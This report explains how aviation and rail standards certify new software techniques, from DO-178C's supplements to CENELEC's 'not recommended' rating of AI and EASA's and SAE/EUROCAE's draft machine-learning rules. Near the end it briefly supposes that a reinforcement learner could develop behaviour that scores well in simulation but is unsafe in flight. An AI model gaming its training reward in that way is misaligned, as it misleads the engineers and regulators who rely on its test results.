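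AdaCore's *Ensure Local Type Consistency (OOP07)* explains that ordinary requirements-based tests do not catch a subclass that cannot replace its parent, because the requirements for a single unit do not cover replacement. DO-332 accepts three kinds of evidence. Developers can test every call with every subclass it might reach, run the parent's tests on each subclass, or prove that each subclass requires no more of the calling code than its parent does and guarantees at least as much. If 30 calls could each reach five subclasses, the first method would take 150 sets of tests, while the second would take five runs of the parent's tests. DO-332 requires this evidence only where the program makes calls that could reach a subclass.

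This technique-based requirement has a clear justification, because code without subclasses cannot fail in this way and its developers would gain nothing from the check.

### Proofs in place of tests

Developers who use DO-333 can replace tests of low-level requirements with proofs if they have written those requirements as formal properties. For the speed controller, one such property is that the speed is above zero after any positive change. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Joyce was unsure what an applicant should submit to show soundness. Cofer and Miller later applied three kinds of formal method to one flight guidance system to illustrate the evidence each could provide.

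DO-333 does not eliminate testing, because the official rationale requires tests to confirm that the software is compatible with the aircraft's hardware. A prover also normally examines source code, and the compiler could introduce an error after the proof, so developers need evidence that the proved properties also hold for the object code. AdaCore calls this an open topic and suggests running the higher-level tests once with the proved properties switched on as automatic checks.

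Code coverage cannot apply where a proof has replaced the tests, so DO-333 substitutes four activities:

- checking every assumption behind the proofs
- checking that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output
- looking for outputs that depend on data they should not depend on
- looking for code that no requirement calls for

Together these serve much the same purposes as code coverage. The committee could write them because it understood what coverage was for.

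### A speed controller that combines the techniques

Suppose a company uses all three techniques to build a speed controller for an airliner. Engineers draw the control logic as a model, and a tool generates object-oriented code from it, with one subclass for each type of engine. They use formal proof to verify the operations that change the speed, and they test everything else. The safety assessment classifies the worst failure condition as hazardous, so the software is level B.

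Under EASA's guidance, all three supplements apply together with DO-178C. The company's certification plan must explain which objectives from each document apply to each component, and how the planned work will meet them. The plan might divide the work as follows.

| Part of the project | Document | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the control logic | DO-331 | Reviews, simulation with a justification for each objective, coverage of the model |
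| Parent class and subclasses | DO-332 | The parent's tests run on every subclass, or a proof that each can replace the parent |
| Proved operations | DO-333 | Proofs, the four activities that replace code coverage, evidence about the object code |
| Tested code | DO-178C | Tests based on requirements, with every decision coming out both ways |
| Code generator and prover | DO-330 | Tool qualification |

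A proof that meets DO-333 can also show that a subclass can replace its parent, as DO-332 requires. However, Joyce reports that the drafters of DO-333 considered it practical to establish coverage of a component by proof or by testing, but not by combining them. A developer that proves most of a component and tests the rest still needs conventional code coverage for that component. AdaCore therefore advises developers to decide during design which components they will prove and which they will test.

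The tools also need evidence, and DO-330 sets five qualification levels for them, with TQL-1 the strictest. The code generator could insert an error into the airborne software, so at level B it needs TQL-2 if the company relies on its output without checking it. The prover could only fail to detect an error, so it normally needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the company uses its results to skip other work. An example is removing a check on memory use because a tool has shown that the program never calls itself. If the code generator is object-oriented, its qualification plan must also take DO-332 into account.

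None of these choices changes the level. The controller would be level B even if programmers had written it by hand without objects, models or proofs.

### How far the precedent applies

DO-178C applies to all airborne software, regardless of the technique used to build it. The software's function determines how strict the requirements are, and the technique changes what evidence is needed. The two are not fully separate, because any objective added for a technique also adds work. Makers of unmanned aircraft complained about the burden of the supplements. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replied that the supplements let developers claim credit for using these techniques, and that developers could avoid the most demanding evidence by not using certain features, such as classes with more than one parent. Rules about evidence can therefore influence which technique a company chooses, even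 when the required level stays the same.

Rules meant to suit any technology can also contain hidden assumptions. DO-178B's objectives were supposed to be independent of technology, but many of them assumed that developers would verify software by testing it. This became a problem when companies wanted to submit proofs. A function-based rule for AI could similarly assume that code is written by hand, and people might not notice until someone submitted a neural network.

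DO-178C came out in December 2011, nineteen years after DO-178B and about two decades after companies started using models in airborne software. The committee worked on it for seven of those years. Elliott reports that the committee's November 2010 meeting was supposed to be its last, but members were still having problems with the supplement on models and some were attacking the one on object-oriented code. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* still lists DO-178C as the current version, with the same three supplements.

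A committee has to know what the original evidence was meant to show before it can replace it with another kind. DO-178B did not give reasons for each objective. Pothon reports that the committee intended to write the reasons down early, which would have helped settle some of its debates, but finished too late for that. NASA researchers later reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C in a report for the FAA. A separate proposal, the Overarching Properties, would let applicants argue from a few general properties instead of a long list of objectives.

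The most important limit on applying this history to machine learning is that all three techniques preserve the link between requirements and code. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes this traceability as one of the proxies evaluators use to judge safety and reliability under DO-178C. A model expresses requirements in another form, object-oriented code can still be traced to requirements, and a proof strengthens the link by showing that the code satisfies them. The supplements could therefore adjust individual objectives and leave the rest of the standard in place. A trained network has no such link between its weights and its requirements, so a supplement for machine learning would have to replace much more of the evidence. The aviation industry took up machine learning in a separate document, ED-324/ARP6983, instead of a fourth supplement to DO-178C.

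## What happened when rail standards rated AI as a technique?

The avionics committees worked out what evidence each new technique called for, while Europe's rail committee took the blunter approach of grading the techniques themselves. Its software standard has tables advising for or against techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL), and one row advises against AI in any software with a SIL. Some in the industry have read this row as a ban, and others were unsure whether it also applied to programmers' tools. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, is now amending the standard to clear up such misunderstandings.

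### How the tables work

Until 2023 the standard for signalling software was EN 50128, last issued in full as CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2011). It covered control and protection systems, such as the interlockings that prevent trains from getting conflicting routes. EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), replaced it and also covers software on board trains. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw any standard that conflicts with EN 50716.

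Engineers set the integrity level before they consult the tables, so the choice of technique does not affect it. They derive the level for the whole system from the risk that a software failure would create. The levels run from SIL 4 down to SIL 1 and then to Basic Integrity, which was called SIL 0 until CENELEC's *SIST EN 50128:2011/A2:2020* (2020) renamed it.

The tables then rate techniques for that level. Developers must use a technique rated Mandatory. If they leave out one rated Highly Recommended, they must record why and what they are using instead. Recommended is a weaker suggestion, and a dash means no recommendation either way. Developers who use a technique rated NR ("positively Not Recommended") must record their reasons. These rows come from Table A.3, which covers software architecture.

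| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully defined interfaces | Highly Recommended | Highly Recommended | Mandatory |
| Defensive programming | – | Highly Recommended | Highly Recommended |
| Error-detecting codes | – | Recommended | Highly Recommended |
| Error-correcting codes | – | – | – |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | NR | NR |

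CENELEC also lists approved combinations of techniques. One combination for SIL 3 and 4 consists of defensive programming, several independently written versions of the program, fully defined interfaces, a structured design method and one further technique, such as modelling. An assessor must accept an approved combination and checks only whether the developer applied it correctly. Developers who choose a different set must justify it, and the assessor may disagree.

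### Where the AI entry came from

The 2011 edition ended with a catalogue of techniques, and the first entry was "Artificial Intelligence Fault Correction". The name suggests a narrow use, in which software works out how to correct a fault it has detected. In the 2023 edition that entry is blank, and the row in Table A.3 covers AI and machine learning in general.

The only three other techniques rated NR in the table also fit the older subject. Backward recovery, forward recovery and dynamic reconfiguration are all ways for software to keep running after a fault. Backward recovery, for example, resets a program to an earlier state, and the program then has to compensate for everything that has happened since. A train with a fault can usually stop, so a railway gains little from software that attempts a repair while the train is moving. That would explain the original caution, but it is irrelevant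 to whether a camera system can recognise a person on the track.

The general industrial standard IEC 61508 has a similar entry. Erskine and Milburn (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, report that it gives AI no recommendation at SIL 1 and rates it "positively not recommended" at every higher level. The rail standard is stricter at SIL 1, perhaps only because its 2023 edition gives SIL 1 and SIL 2 the same rating for every technique. The committee therefore could not leave AI unrated at SIL 1 while advising against it at SIL 2.

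### What a developer must do to use AI anyway

A company that wants to put a learned obstacle detector on a train at SIL 3 must explain its reasons in the project's quality assurance plan, or in a document the plan refers to, and the assessor decides whether they are good enough. Critical Software's *AI in railway software* advertises a white paper on why Table A.3 "prohibits" AI at any SIL, but the standard's definition of NR contradicts this.

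The rating adds little to the work the standard requires. If CENELEC deleted the AI row, a developer would still have to justify in writing that the technique is effective and suitable, as with any technique that no table mentions. But the rating is likely to make people more reluctant to use or accept AI. An assessor who accepts an NR technique is going against the committee's published advice, and a manager may prefer a design that doesn't need the argument.

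Other requirements in the standard would be much harder for the company to meet. Traceability is Mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, and CENELEC does not let developers substitute a written rationale. The company could trace the requirement "detect obstacles" to the network as a whole, but not to its individual weights. The standard also highly recommends measuring code coverage, which shows very little about a network. Developers may use other coverage measures if they can justify them, but there is no agreed measure for networks. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded that they could not use the rail standards to validate their detector, and removing the NR rating would not have changed that.

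### The committee's reasons for caution

In an annex to EN 50716, CENELEC explains its concerns about machine learning. Rail developers break system requirements down into software requirements, then into an architecture and components, and check the result at each step. Training does not follow this process. But people can still write much of the software around a learned component under the ordinary rules, including the program that holds the weights, the training algorithm and the platform that runs the trained network. The four problems CENELEC describes concern the training data and the trained result, and it was not confident that any technique, existing or under development, would solve them.

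Training data must cover enough situations that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet one they do not represent. Developers turn to machine learning where they cannot write down the full requirements, so they have no list of situations to check the data against. The data must also be nearly complete. Under the limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour that Gleirscher and colleagues adopted, a single kind of obstacle that the network always misses would reach the limit by itself if it appeared once in about 1,100 years of running.

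Trained software is harder to verify because engineers cannot analyse its structure. They do not know how much of it their tests have covered, and CENELEC adds that they cannot make up for this with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. CENELEC's claim is too broad for small networks like those of ACAS Xu, because verification tools can prove some of their properties.

Machine learning is useful because a network can generalise to scenes that nobody specified. This makes validation hard, because the developer must check whether the network "has learned the correct function" for those scenes too. Small changes to a picture can also completely change how a network classifies it. CENELEC attributes this partly to networks learning statistical correlations rather than causes.

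None of these problems applies to an expert system with twenty hand-written rules. The annex says that AI covers a wide range of techniques, but it discusses only machine learning because that is the most relevant to rail software. Yet Table A.3 gives all of AI the same rating. The Thales engineers reported that simple rule-based systems have already passed certification under existing standards, so the label covers software that CENELEC's reasons don't apply to.

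### Rating properties instead of names

The same revision took the opposite approach to programming languages. The 2011 edition rated languages by name. AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* reproduces the row for Ada, which was Recommended at Basic Integrity and Highly Recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A list of names goes out of date as new languages appear, and it doesn't account for how carefully a language is used.

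EN 50716 instead rates seven properties that a language should have. The language's semantics should be defined and documented, so that engineers know exactly what each element makes the computer do. This is Mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. The other six properties are Highly Recommended from SIL 1 upwards. They are a strong type system, which can catch mistakes such as using text where the program needs a number, and support for modules, comments, static analysis, testing and measuring test coverage. Developers should also look for weaknesses in their chosen language and write coding rules to compensate. CENELEC gives the example of pointers in C, which refer directly to places in memory and often lead to errors. A team can therefore use C if it controls the risky parts. CENELEC also removed the catalogue's entries on object-oriented programming, procedural programming and ladder diagrams, and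 expanded the AI entry from fault correction to the whole field.

CENELEC could try the same approach with AI. A table might rate a component on whether engineers can trace its behaviour to requirements, whether a person or a tool can analyse it, whether test coverage can be measured meaningfully, and whether it always responds in time. An expert system with twenty rules could do well, and so could a linear regression with three coefficients, even though it learns them from data. A small collision-avoidance network might meet the analysis criterion with a mathematical proof. A large image network would fail several criteria, but it currently gets the same rating as the other three.

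The analogy with programming languages is limited because the properties of a learned component belong to one trained network and can change with retraining. An engineer can check most properties of a language from its definition and tools before anyone writes the product, and the results hold for every project that uses the language. Some of the most important properties of a learned component, such as whether its training data are complete enough, have no accepted test. A Mandatory row for complete data would therefore restrict image networks on trains more than the NR rating does, since developers can use an NR technique if they give a rationale. But developers would know what they had to show, and expert systems would no longer have the same rating as deep networks.

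The standard also admits software that was not developed under its rules, such as open-source or off-the-shelf products. At SIL 3 and 4, the developer must analyse how the product could fail, detect its failures and protect the rest of the system from them. The developer may also use statistical evidence. These conditions concern what the product does and how it could cause harm. The developer must also show that the product meets its requirements and describe its functions and limits precisely. That is feasible for a library that calculates square roots, but not for a neural-network detector, because its developers do not know its limits.

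### The draft amendment of April 2026

BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications* proposes the amendment to correct misunderstandings without changing the standard's basic requirements. The amendment was intended to state that Table A.3 does not strictly apply to development tools, and to acknowledge that AI can be useful in software that is not critical to safety, where the table gives no recommendation. The changes were broadly editorial because standards for checking AI in safety-critical systems were still at an early stage, which made looser provisions hard to justify.

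The draft, prA1, appears on iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Railway Applications*. It limits the techniques in Table A.3 to the architecture of run-time functions, which operate in the finished system. The table would not apply directly to development tools or to the production of source code and application data, such as the track layout that configures a signalling program for one station. The draft leaves the ratings and the definition of NR unchanged, so it does little to correct the belief that NR means "prohibited".

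CENELEC also revised the annex on AI. The draft drops the 2023 edition's statement that only industries without rigorous software verification were integrating AI into their products and processes. A passage about integrity levels also changes slightly. The 2023 edition refers to a machine-learning application that has to meet a specific SIL, while the draft refers to machine learning that implements a function with a specific SIL. Both versions require the overall software to reach an "integrity level consistent with the requirements of the function to be performed". They add that machine learning will not replace the existing techniques for high-integrity software, and that developers will need to supplement and enhance those techniques to ensure the integrity of the training process and the trained software.

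A new passage describes generative AI as a subset of AI that creates new content from patterns in its training data. Its examples all come from software development:

- writing code from a specification in ordinary language
- deriving test cases from requirements
- producing documentation from code
- comparing test results with the expected ones

A language model that ran as part of a SIL 2 function on the train would still have an NR rating.

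CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to comment on the draft amendment. The Estonian standards body, EVS, listed it as a draft that month (*Railway Applications*, 2026), and iTeh Standards gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date. The 2023 text applies until CENELEC publishes the amendment.

### AI as a development tool

Table A.3 guides the design of software that will run in the railway, so it does not suit tools well. EN 50716 already has separate rules for tools, based on the harm their mistakes could do. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce no output that contributes to the finished software. T2 tools help with testing or checking, so they could miss a defect but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the finished software, so they could insert an error. According to the draft, AI can be part of a tool in any of the three classes.

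A language model that writes code for a SIL 3 function is therefore a T3 tool. The developer needs evidence that the tool's output conforms to its specification, or that any errors in it will be detected. The developer can rely on a record of successful use, but this is difficult when the supplier keeps changing the model. Another option is to check the output itself. The generated code is still conventional software, and if engineers review, trace and test it as thoroughly as a colleague's code, the assessor can examine the same evidence in both cases.

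This approach doesn't work for a learned detector. A developer might try to classify the training program as a T3 tool because its output, the network, also ends up on the train. But Table A.3 still applies to the network because it runs on the train. The developer would also have to show that the tool's output conforms to a specification, and no specification defines what the weights should be.

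Developers may use only justified versions of T2 tools from SIL 1 upwards and of T3 tools at every level, and they must justify each new version. AI tools can make this rule hard to follow, because a supplier may change or withdraw a cloud-based model during the decades that a train is in service. The draft therefore advises developers to record the versions of models and data that a tool depends on, and to consider solutions such as keeping local copies.

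iTeh Standards lists the independence of roles among the topics of the draft's guidance on AI tools. EN 50716 separates the people who write software from those who check it, partly so that they do not share the same misconceptions. If a programmer and a tester both ask the same language model to interpret a requirement, they could make the same mistake without ever speaking to each other. The standard defines these roles in terms of people, groups and organisations, so two engineers could satisfy the rules on independence while relying on one model.

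### Attempts to justify machine learning on trains

Railways have wanted to use machine learning for years. Erskine and Milburn reported in 2019 that the French operator SNCF hoped to run fully autonomous trains by 2025, and that its prototype passenger train would use AI to react to hazards on the track. They expected developers to build the safety argument gradually, first from tests in extreme conditions and then from service with a driver on board. The driver would limit the danger while evidence accumulated, though service experience alone could not confirm that a system met the strictest targets. According to the engineers at Alstom, the industry was still not using AI for such tasks in 2026.

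Regulators had little experience to draw on either. EPSF, the French rail safety authority, published *Artificial intelligence* (2023) a week before CENELEC approved EN 50716. It was a first attempt to set out the conditions for authorising machine learning in safety-critical rail systems. The working group acknowledged that EPSF had no expertise in machine learning and hoped to start a discussion between rail and machine learning specialists.

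*Anwendung künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik*, an article from the train and signalling maker Siemens Mobility, points out that driverless metros are already normal and that trains operate in simpler conditions than cars. It also examines the fundamental problems engineers must solve before an AI system may take sole responsibility for a safety decision. Many designs avoid giving AI that responsibility. Gleirscher and colleagues put a conventional channel beside their network, and EN 50716 recommends a "safety bag", an independent computer that keeps the main one from doing anything unsafe.

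A component's responsibility for safety also depends on the rest of the railway. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) assigns SILs to automated driving functions, whose failures could cause accidents with multiple deaths, after taking account of existing protection such as the independent system that stops a train from exceeding its speed limit. Under the same approach, AI could avoid an NR rating if other systems controlled a hazard so well that the AI's part in safety fell below SIL 1. The AI would then need only Basic Integrity, and Table A.3 does not advise against AI at that level.

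The developer would then have to keep the AI from interfering with more critical software. EN 50716 requires every component in a program to meet the program's highest integrity level unless the developer can show that the less critical components cannot disturb the more critical ones. An image network must not overwrite data that the braking software uses, for example, or take so much processor time that a brake command arrives late. If the developer cannot show this, the network has to meet the braking software's integrity level, and the NR rating applies again.

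## How are aviation authorities writing requirements for machine learning and symbolic AI?

In its rail table, CENELEC advises developers against AI but doesn't say what evidence would make it acceptable. Aviation bodies are trying to specify that evidence, starting with the techniques they understand best. SAE International, a standards body for vehicles and aircraft, is drafting a machine learning standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) with EUROCAE. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI more broadly. Neither project had produced a final text by autumn 2026.

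### The machine learning constituent

SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019, and it began by asking what existing certification assumes. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, names three assumptions, none of which holds for a learned component: engineers work from knowledge they have written down as requirements and models, people design the software so that other people can understand and audit it, and the source code traces back to what the function has to do.

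The committee decided to fill this gap and leave the existing standards alone. Engineers would still assess hazards for the whole aircraft and use DO-178C for conventional software. The new rules apply within the machine learning constituent, which contains one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Assessors treat the constituent as a single entity whether it consists of software, hardware or both. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, it forms an extra level between a system and an item, aviation's word for an individual piece of hardware or software.

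*CoDANN II*, by the Swiss company Daedalean and the regulator EASA, examines a camera system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Such a system might use one program to crop and rescale each picture, a neural network to mark anything that looks like an aircraft, and another program to decide whether to sound a warning. The constituent would contain the network and the rescaling program, even if people wrote that program by hand. A network trained on sharp pictures may fail on pictures that the rescaling has blurred, and a team that assessed the two separately could miss the problem. The warning logic could stay outside the constituent and follow DO-178C.

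A constituent can also be smaller than an item. For example, if a fuel gauge used a tiny neural network to correct one sensor reading inside an otherwise ordinary program, the constituent would be only that part of the program.

### A cap on what learned software may do

The first issue of ED-324 covers only supervised models that stop changing once training ends. In supervised learning, developers give the model examples with the right answers, such as pictures in which people have labelled the aeroplanes, birds and drones. Developers can use the first issue only if the safety assessment calls for DAL C, the level for major failure conditions, or a lower level. The committee sets corresponding limits for air traffic management.

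This rule limits which functions a product may perform based on the technique it uses. For example, a traffic detector could be hand-written or learned. If it only helps a pilot who is also looking out of the window, missing an aircraft might count as a major failure condition, and both versions have a standard to follow. If it steers an aircraft with no pilot, a miss could cause a collision, so the software would probably be DAL A. The maker of the hand-written detector could then work through the 71 objectives of DO-178C, but the maker of the learned detector would have no standard for its network, however well it did in tests, and would have to negotiate with the authority.

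The committee justifies the cap by the uncertainty that comes with a new technique. The flight time needed for testing is another reason to set the cap at about this level. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could gather the 300,000 failure-free hours needed for the DAL C limit in one year, but would need 100 years for the DAL B limit and 10,000 years for the DAL A limit. Authorities accept conventional software at DAL A because they trust how developers build it, and they could raise the cap if they came to trust the new process for learned software as much.

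The cap applies to the item, which can have a lower level than the function it serves. ARP4754, the main guideline for aircraft systems, lets designers assign a lower level to one item when an independent item protects against the same failure. A learned detector at DAL C could therefore contribute to a more critical function if a conventional system provided that protection.

In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first SAE ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and in October 2026 EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

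### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA introduced the term "learning assurance" for the work that makes up for the missing link between requirements and code. It aims to give confidence that the training data are correct and complete, and that the model performs well on data it has never seen. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, so the process looks like a W.

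1. Engineers write requirements for the constituent. They might ask it to find 99.9% of aircraft within three kilometres, and they list the weather, light and altitudes in which it must do so.
2. They collect and label pictures that cover those conditions, check the labels, and set some pictures aside for testing.
3. They choose a type of network, a training method and measures of success, and then train the network.
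4. They test the trained network on pictures it has not seen, and check that small changes to a picture do not change the answer.
5. They convert the network so that it runs on the aircraft's computer. This often means storing the weights with fewer digits, which can alter some answers.
6. They test the converted network on that computer and look for any loss of performance.
7. Someone independent checks the data and the training again.

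Testers then check the larger system against its requirements in the usual way. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's Guillaume Soudain calls the independent check "a final gate" before this more traditional verification.

The requirement in the first step allows the software to be wrong some of the time. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Showing a 99.9% detection rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 test encounters without a miss. The encounters must be independent, so 3,000 frames of one passing aircraft would count as little more than one encounter.

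Engineers must then decide whether a 99.9% detection rate is enough. If another aircraft comes close once in ten flight hours, the detector will miss one every 10,000 hours. If every miss leads to a major failure condition, this is ten times the allowed rate, and something else, such as a transponder signal or the pilot, would have to catch nine out of ten misses. The detection rate the network needs therefore depends on its function and on the rest of the aircraft, although how it is tested depends on the technique.

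### Declared conditions in place of traceability

An assessor cannot trace a network's answer to a requirement, so EASA relies on the operational design domain, the declared conditions in which the component is meant to work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online summary of the opening chapters of EASA's newest guidance, reports that EASA calls this a "proxy" for traceability. For example, an assessor who can't tell which rule produced a warning can still check whether the input image came from the declared conditions. EASA wants a description of the conditions for the whole system and a more detailed one for the AI. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that developers also use the more detailed description to choose their data.

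For the traffic detector, the domain might consist of visibility, altitude, the angle of the sun, the background and the type of the other aircraft. If engineers divide each into ten bands, they get 100,000 combinations and can count how many appear in the data. A combination with no pictures, such as a glider against snow in low sun, is a little like a line of code that no test has run. It may indicate missing data or a condition the developer should exclude from the domain.

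The proxy is weaker than traceability because it depends on people listing the right conditions. Suppose the network performs poorly on white aircraft and the domain does not include colour. The engineers could fill all 100,000 combinations with pictures of red aircraft and never notice the problem. Good coverage of a combination also shows only that the developers had data for it, not that the network will be right about the next picture. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, describes research on data completeness, robustness and performance on new data as central to making AI assurance practicable.

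The same check would be useful for a hand-written traffic detector, whose specification could also omit gliders. EASA attaches the requirement to AI because conventional software already has traceability, but traceability does not reveal such omissions.

### From proposed rules to a wider concept paper

EASA has developed its guidance in a series of concept papers, which set out objectives but have no legal force. Issue 01 (2021) covered only machine learning that assists people, and Issue 02 (March 2024) added machine learning that acts under human oversight. Companies did not have to wait for binding rules, because EASA can set special conditions for individual projects. EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already using such conditions to apply its early concept papers to certification projects.

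The binding rules come from the EU AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk AI apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take those requirements into account. EASA responded in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA's concept paper uses the Act's definition of AI as software that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Coverage therefore depends on technique, so a hand-written program that does the same job as an AI system stays under the older rules.

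According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the NPA covers supervised and unsupervised learning, the latter being when software finds patterns in data without labelled answers. EASA plans to add other techniques later. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as "technology-independent", but that description can only apply across the techniques the NPA covers.

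EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June. It adds symbolic AI, advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The three drafts now have different scopes.

| Draft | Techniques | Other limits | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Supervised learning, fixed after training | Up to DAL C | Publication due 31 December 2026 |
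| NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | AI that assists people or works with them | Comments closed in March; EASA had not yet responded in September |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Also reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, hybrids and language models | Artificial general intelligence excluded | Comments closed on 12 August |

A company that uses unsupervised learning to spot unusual engine vibrations would fall under EASA's proposed rules but outside the first issue of the industry standard. It would know what it had to achieve but have no agreed industry method for showing that it had done so.

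### Where symbolic AI begins

Issue 03 distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional rule-based programs. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that people write every rule of a traditional program into the code and can trace it, whereas a symbolic system has a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences from a knowledge base. EASA therefore sees a need for new oversight.

A program that advises a crew where to land in an emergency could be conventional software, with an instruction to suggest the second-nearest airport whenever the nearest is closed. Alternatively, a team could store facts about runways, weather and aircraft, add general rules such as "a wet runway lengthens the landing", and let an engine work out which airports are usable. The engine would derive the answer for a heavy aircraft and a short, wet runway without anyone on the team having written it down. One wrong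 fact about runway length could therefore make many answers wrong.

EASA classifies a program as AI by how it works, regardless of how hard it is to check. A reasoning engine with twenty rules would count as AI even though an assessor could read all the rules in an afternoon, while a hand-written program with 10,000 branches would not. The Thales engineers' distinction between simple expert systems and advanced reasoning engines is closer to the reason for asking for different evidence, but a regulator would have to say where "simple" ends. EASA's distinction is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on the program's size.

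Only the material in the first V of the W-shaped process changes with the technique. It is training data for machine learning, the knowledge base for symbolic AI, and presumably the practice scenarios for reinforcement learning. The developer has to show that this material is correct, complete and representative. Leaving a runway's weight limit out of the landing adviser's knowledge base has an effect similar to that of a gap in a network's training pictures.

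Issue 03 also covers large language models and hybrids of learned and symbolic AI. EASA would allow an applicant to use an off-the-shelf language model, but only for less critical functions and after careful evaluation of its performance. This is a large concession, because the applicant did not train the model and may never see its training data, which is where learning assurance normally starts. Without those data, most of the evidence has to come from tests of the finished model.

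EASA covers only systems with specific jobs in defined contexts. It excludes artificial general intelligence as "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified" but includes language models, so coverage appears to depend on the job the applicant gives the model rather than the range of things the model could do.

### How strict the rules are

The amount of work EASA expects would depend on criticality and AI level, neither of which depends on the technique. EASA expresses criticality as a development assurance level (DAL) for aircraft and as a similar software assurance level for air traffic systems. The AI level describes how much authority people have handed to the system.

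| AI level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1A | AI sharpens what a person perceives |
| 1B | AI helps a person choose a decision or action |
| 2A | AI acts to help a person reach that person's goal, and the person can override it |
| 2B | AI and a person pursue a shared goal, and the person can override it |
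| 3A | AI decides and acts, and a person steps in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | AI decides and acts with no person involved |

Every applicant must describe the system in full and assess its safety, security and ethics. The depth of the remaining work, which covers assurance of the AI itself, design for human users, and control of the extra risks of advanced automation, depends on the two scales. A learned landing adviser and a symbolic one, both rated Level 1B and DAL C, would therefore face equally strict rules, although the first maker would submit evidence about training data and the second about a knowledge base.

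A system's AI level can change even if its reasoning software stays the same. Kairós Aeroespacial, one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA ran in September 2026, makes a cockpit system that helps crews compare options. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", which would suggest Level 1B. If a later version used the same reasoning software but selected an option and carried it out unless the pilot objected, it would move to Level 2.

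EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step when an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set floor. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for the accidents it prevents. If a reduction from DAL B to DAL C also counted under ED-324, it would bring some learned components within that standard's cap. The same reasoning applies to hand-written software that prevents as many accidents, so it would be hard to justify offering the credit only to AI.

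### Tools that engineers rely on

EASA told the Asia-Pacific regulators that AI tools used to help people do safety work on the ground may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. DO-330 applies much the same logic to code generators, and a test based on verifying the output works equally well for a tool with no AI in it.

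The word "fully" excludes some common ways of working. Suppose an airline uses an image network to look for cracks in photographs of turbine blades. If an inspector also examines every blade without seeing the network's results, the airline may not need to qualify the tool. If the inspector examines only the blades that the network flags, the airline is relying on the network for the rest, and any crack it misses would go into service. The same problem arises when a language model drafts tests from requirements. An engineer who reviews each test will catch a wrong one but may not notice a missing one.

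### Systems that keep learning

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to change. An authority can approve a fixed network much as it approves any other version of a program, because the aircraft runs the software that the developer tested. If the network keeps learning in service, the test results apply to an earlier version. Two aircraft whose networks have learned from different data could even behave differently under a single approval.

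The difference is sometimes confused with randomness. EUROCAE writes in its working group's objectives that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but The Air Current points out that a frozen model on suitable hardware may always give the same output for the same input. The model can still surprise its developers, because they have not seen its output for every image. Freezing it makes unexpected outputs repeatable, so an investigator can reproduce a failure and engineers can test a correction.

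Regulators could write a requirement for systems that change in service without mentioning machine learning. It would also cover a hand-written controller that adjusts its own settings in flight, since that too behaves differently after approval. The first issue of ED-324 excludes systems that keep learning in service, and the roadmap's distinction would let the FAA treat them separately until someone works out how to approve them.

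### Can one technique at a time keep up?

SAE International and EUROCAE defend what they call "an incremental and cautious approach". Their strongest reason is that evidence suited to one technique doesn't always suit another. Testers can check a supervised detector's answers against labelled pictures, but they have no list of correct answers for a reinforcement learner that manages an aircraft's descent. The learner may also develop behaviour that scores well in the simulator but would be unsafe in the air. A single set of detailed objectives for both would probably fit one of them badly, just as DO-178B's objectives were a poor fit for formal proof.

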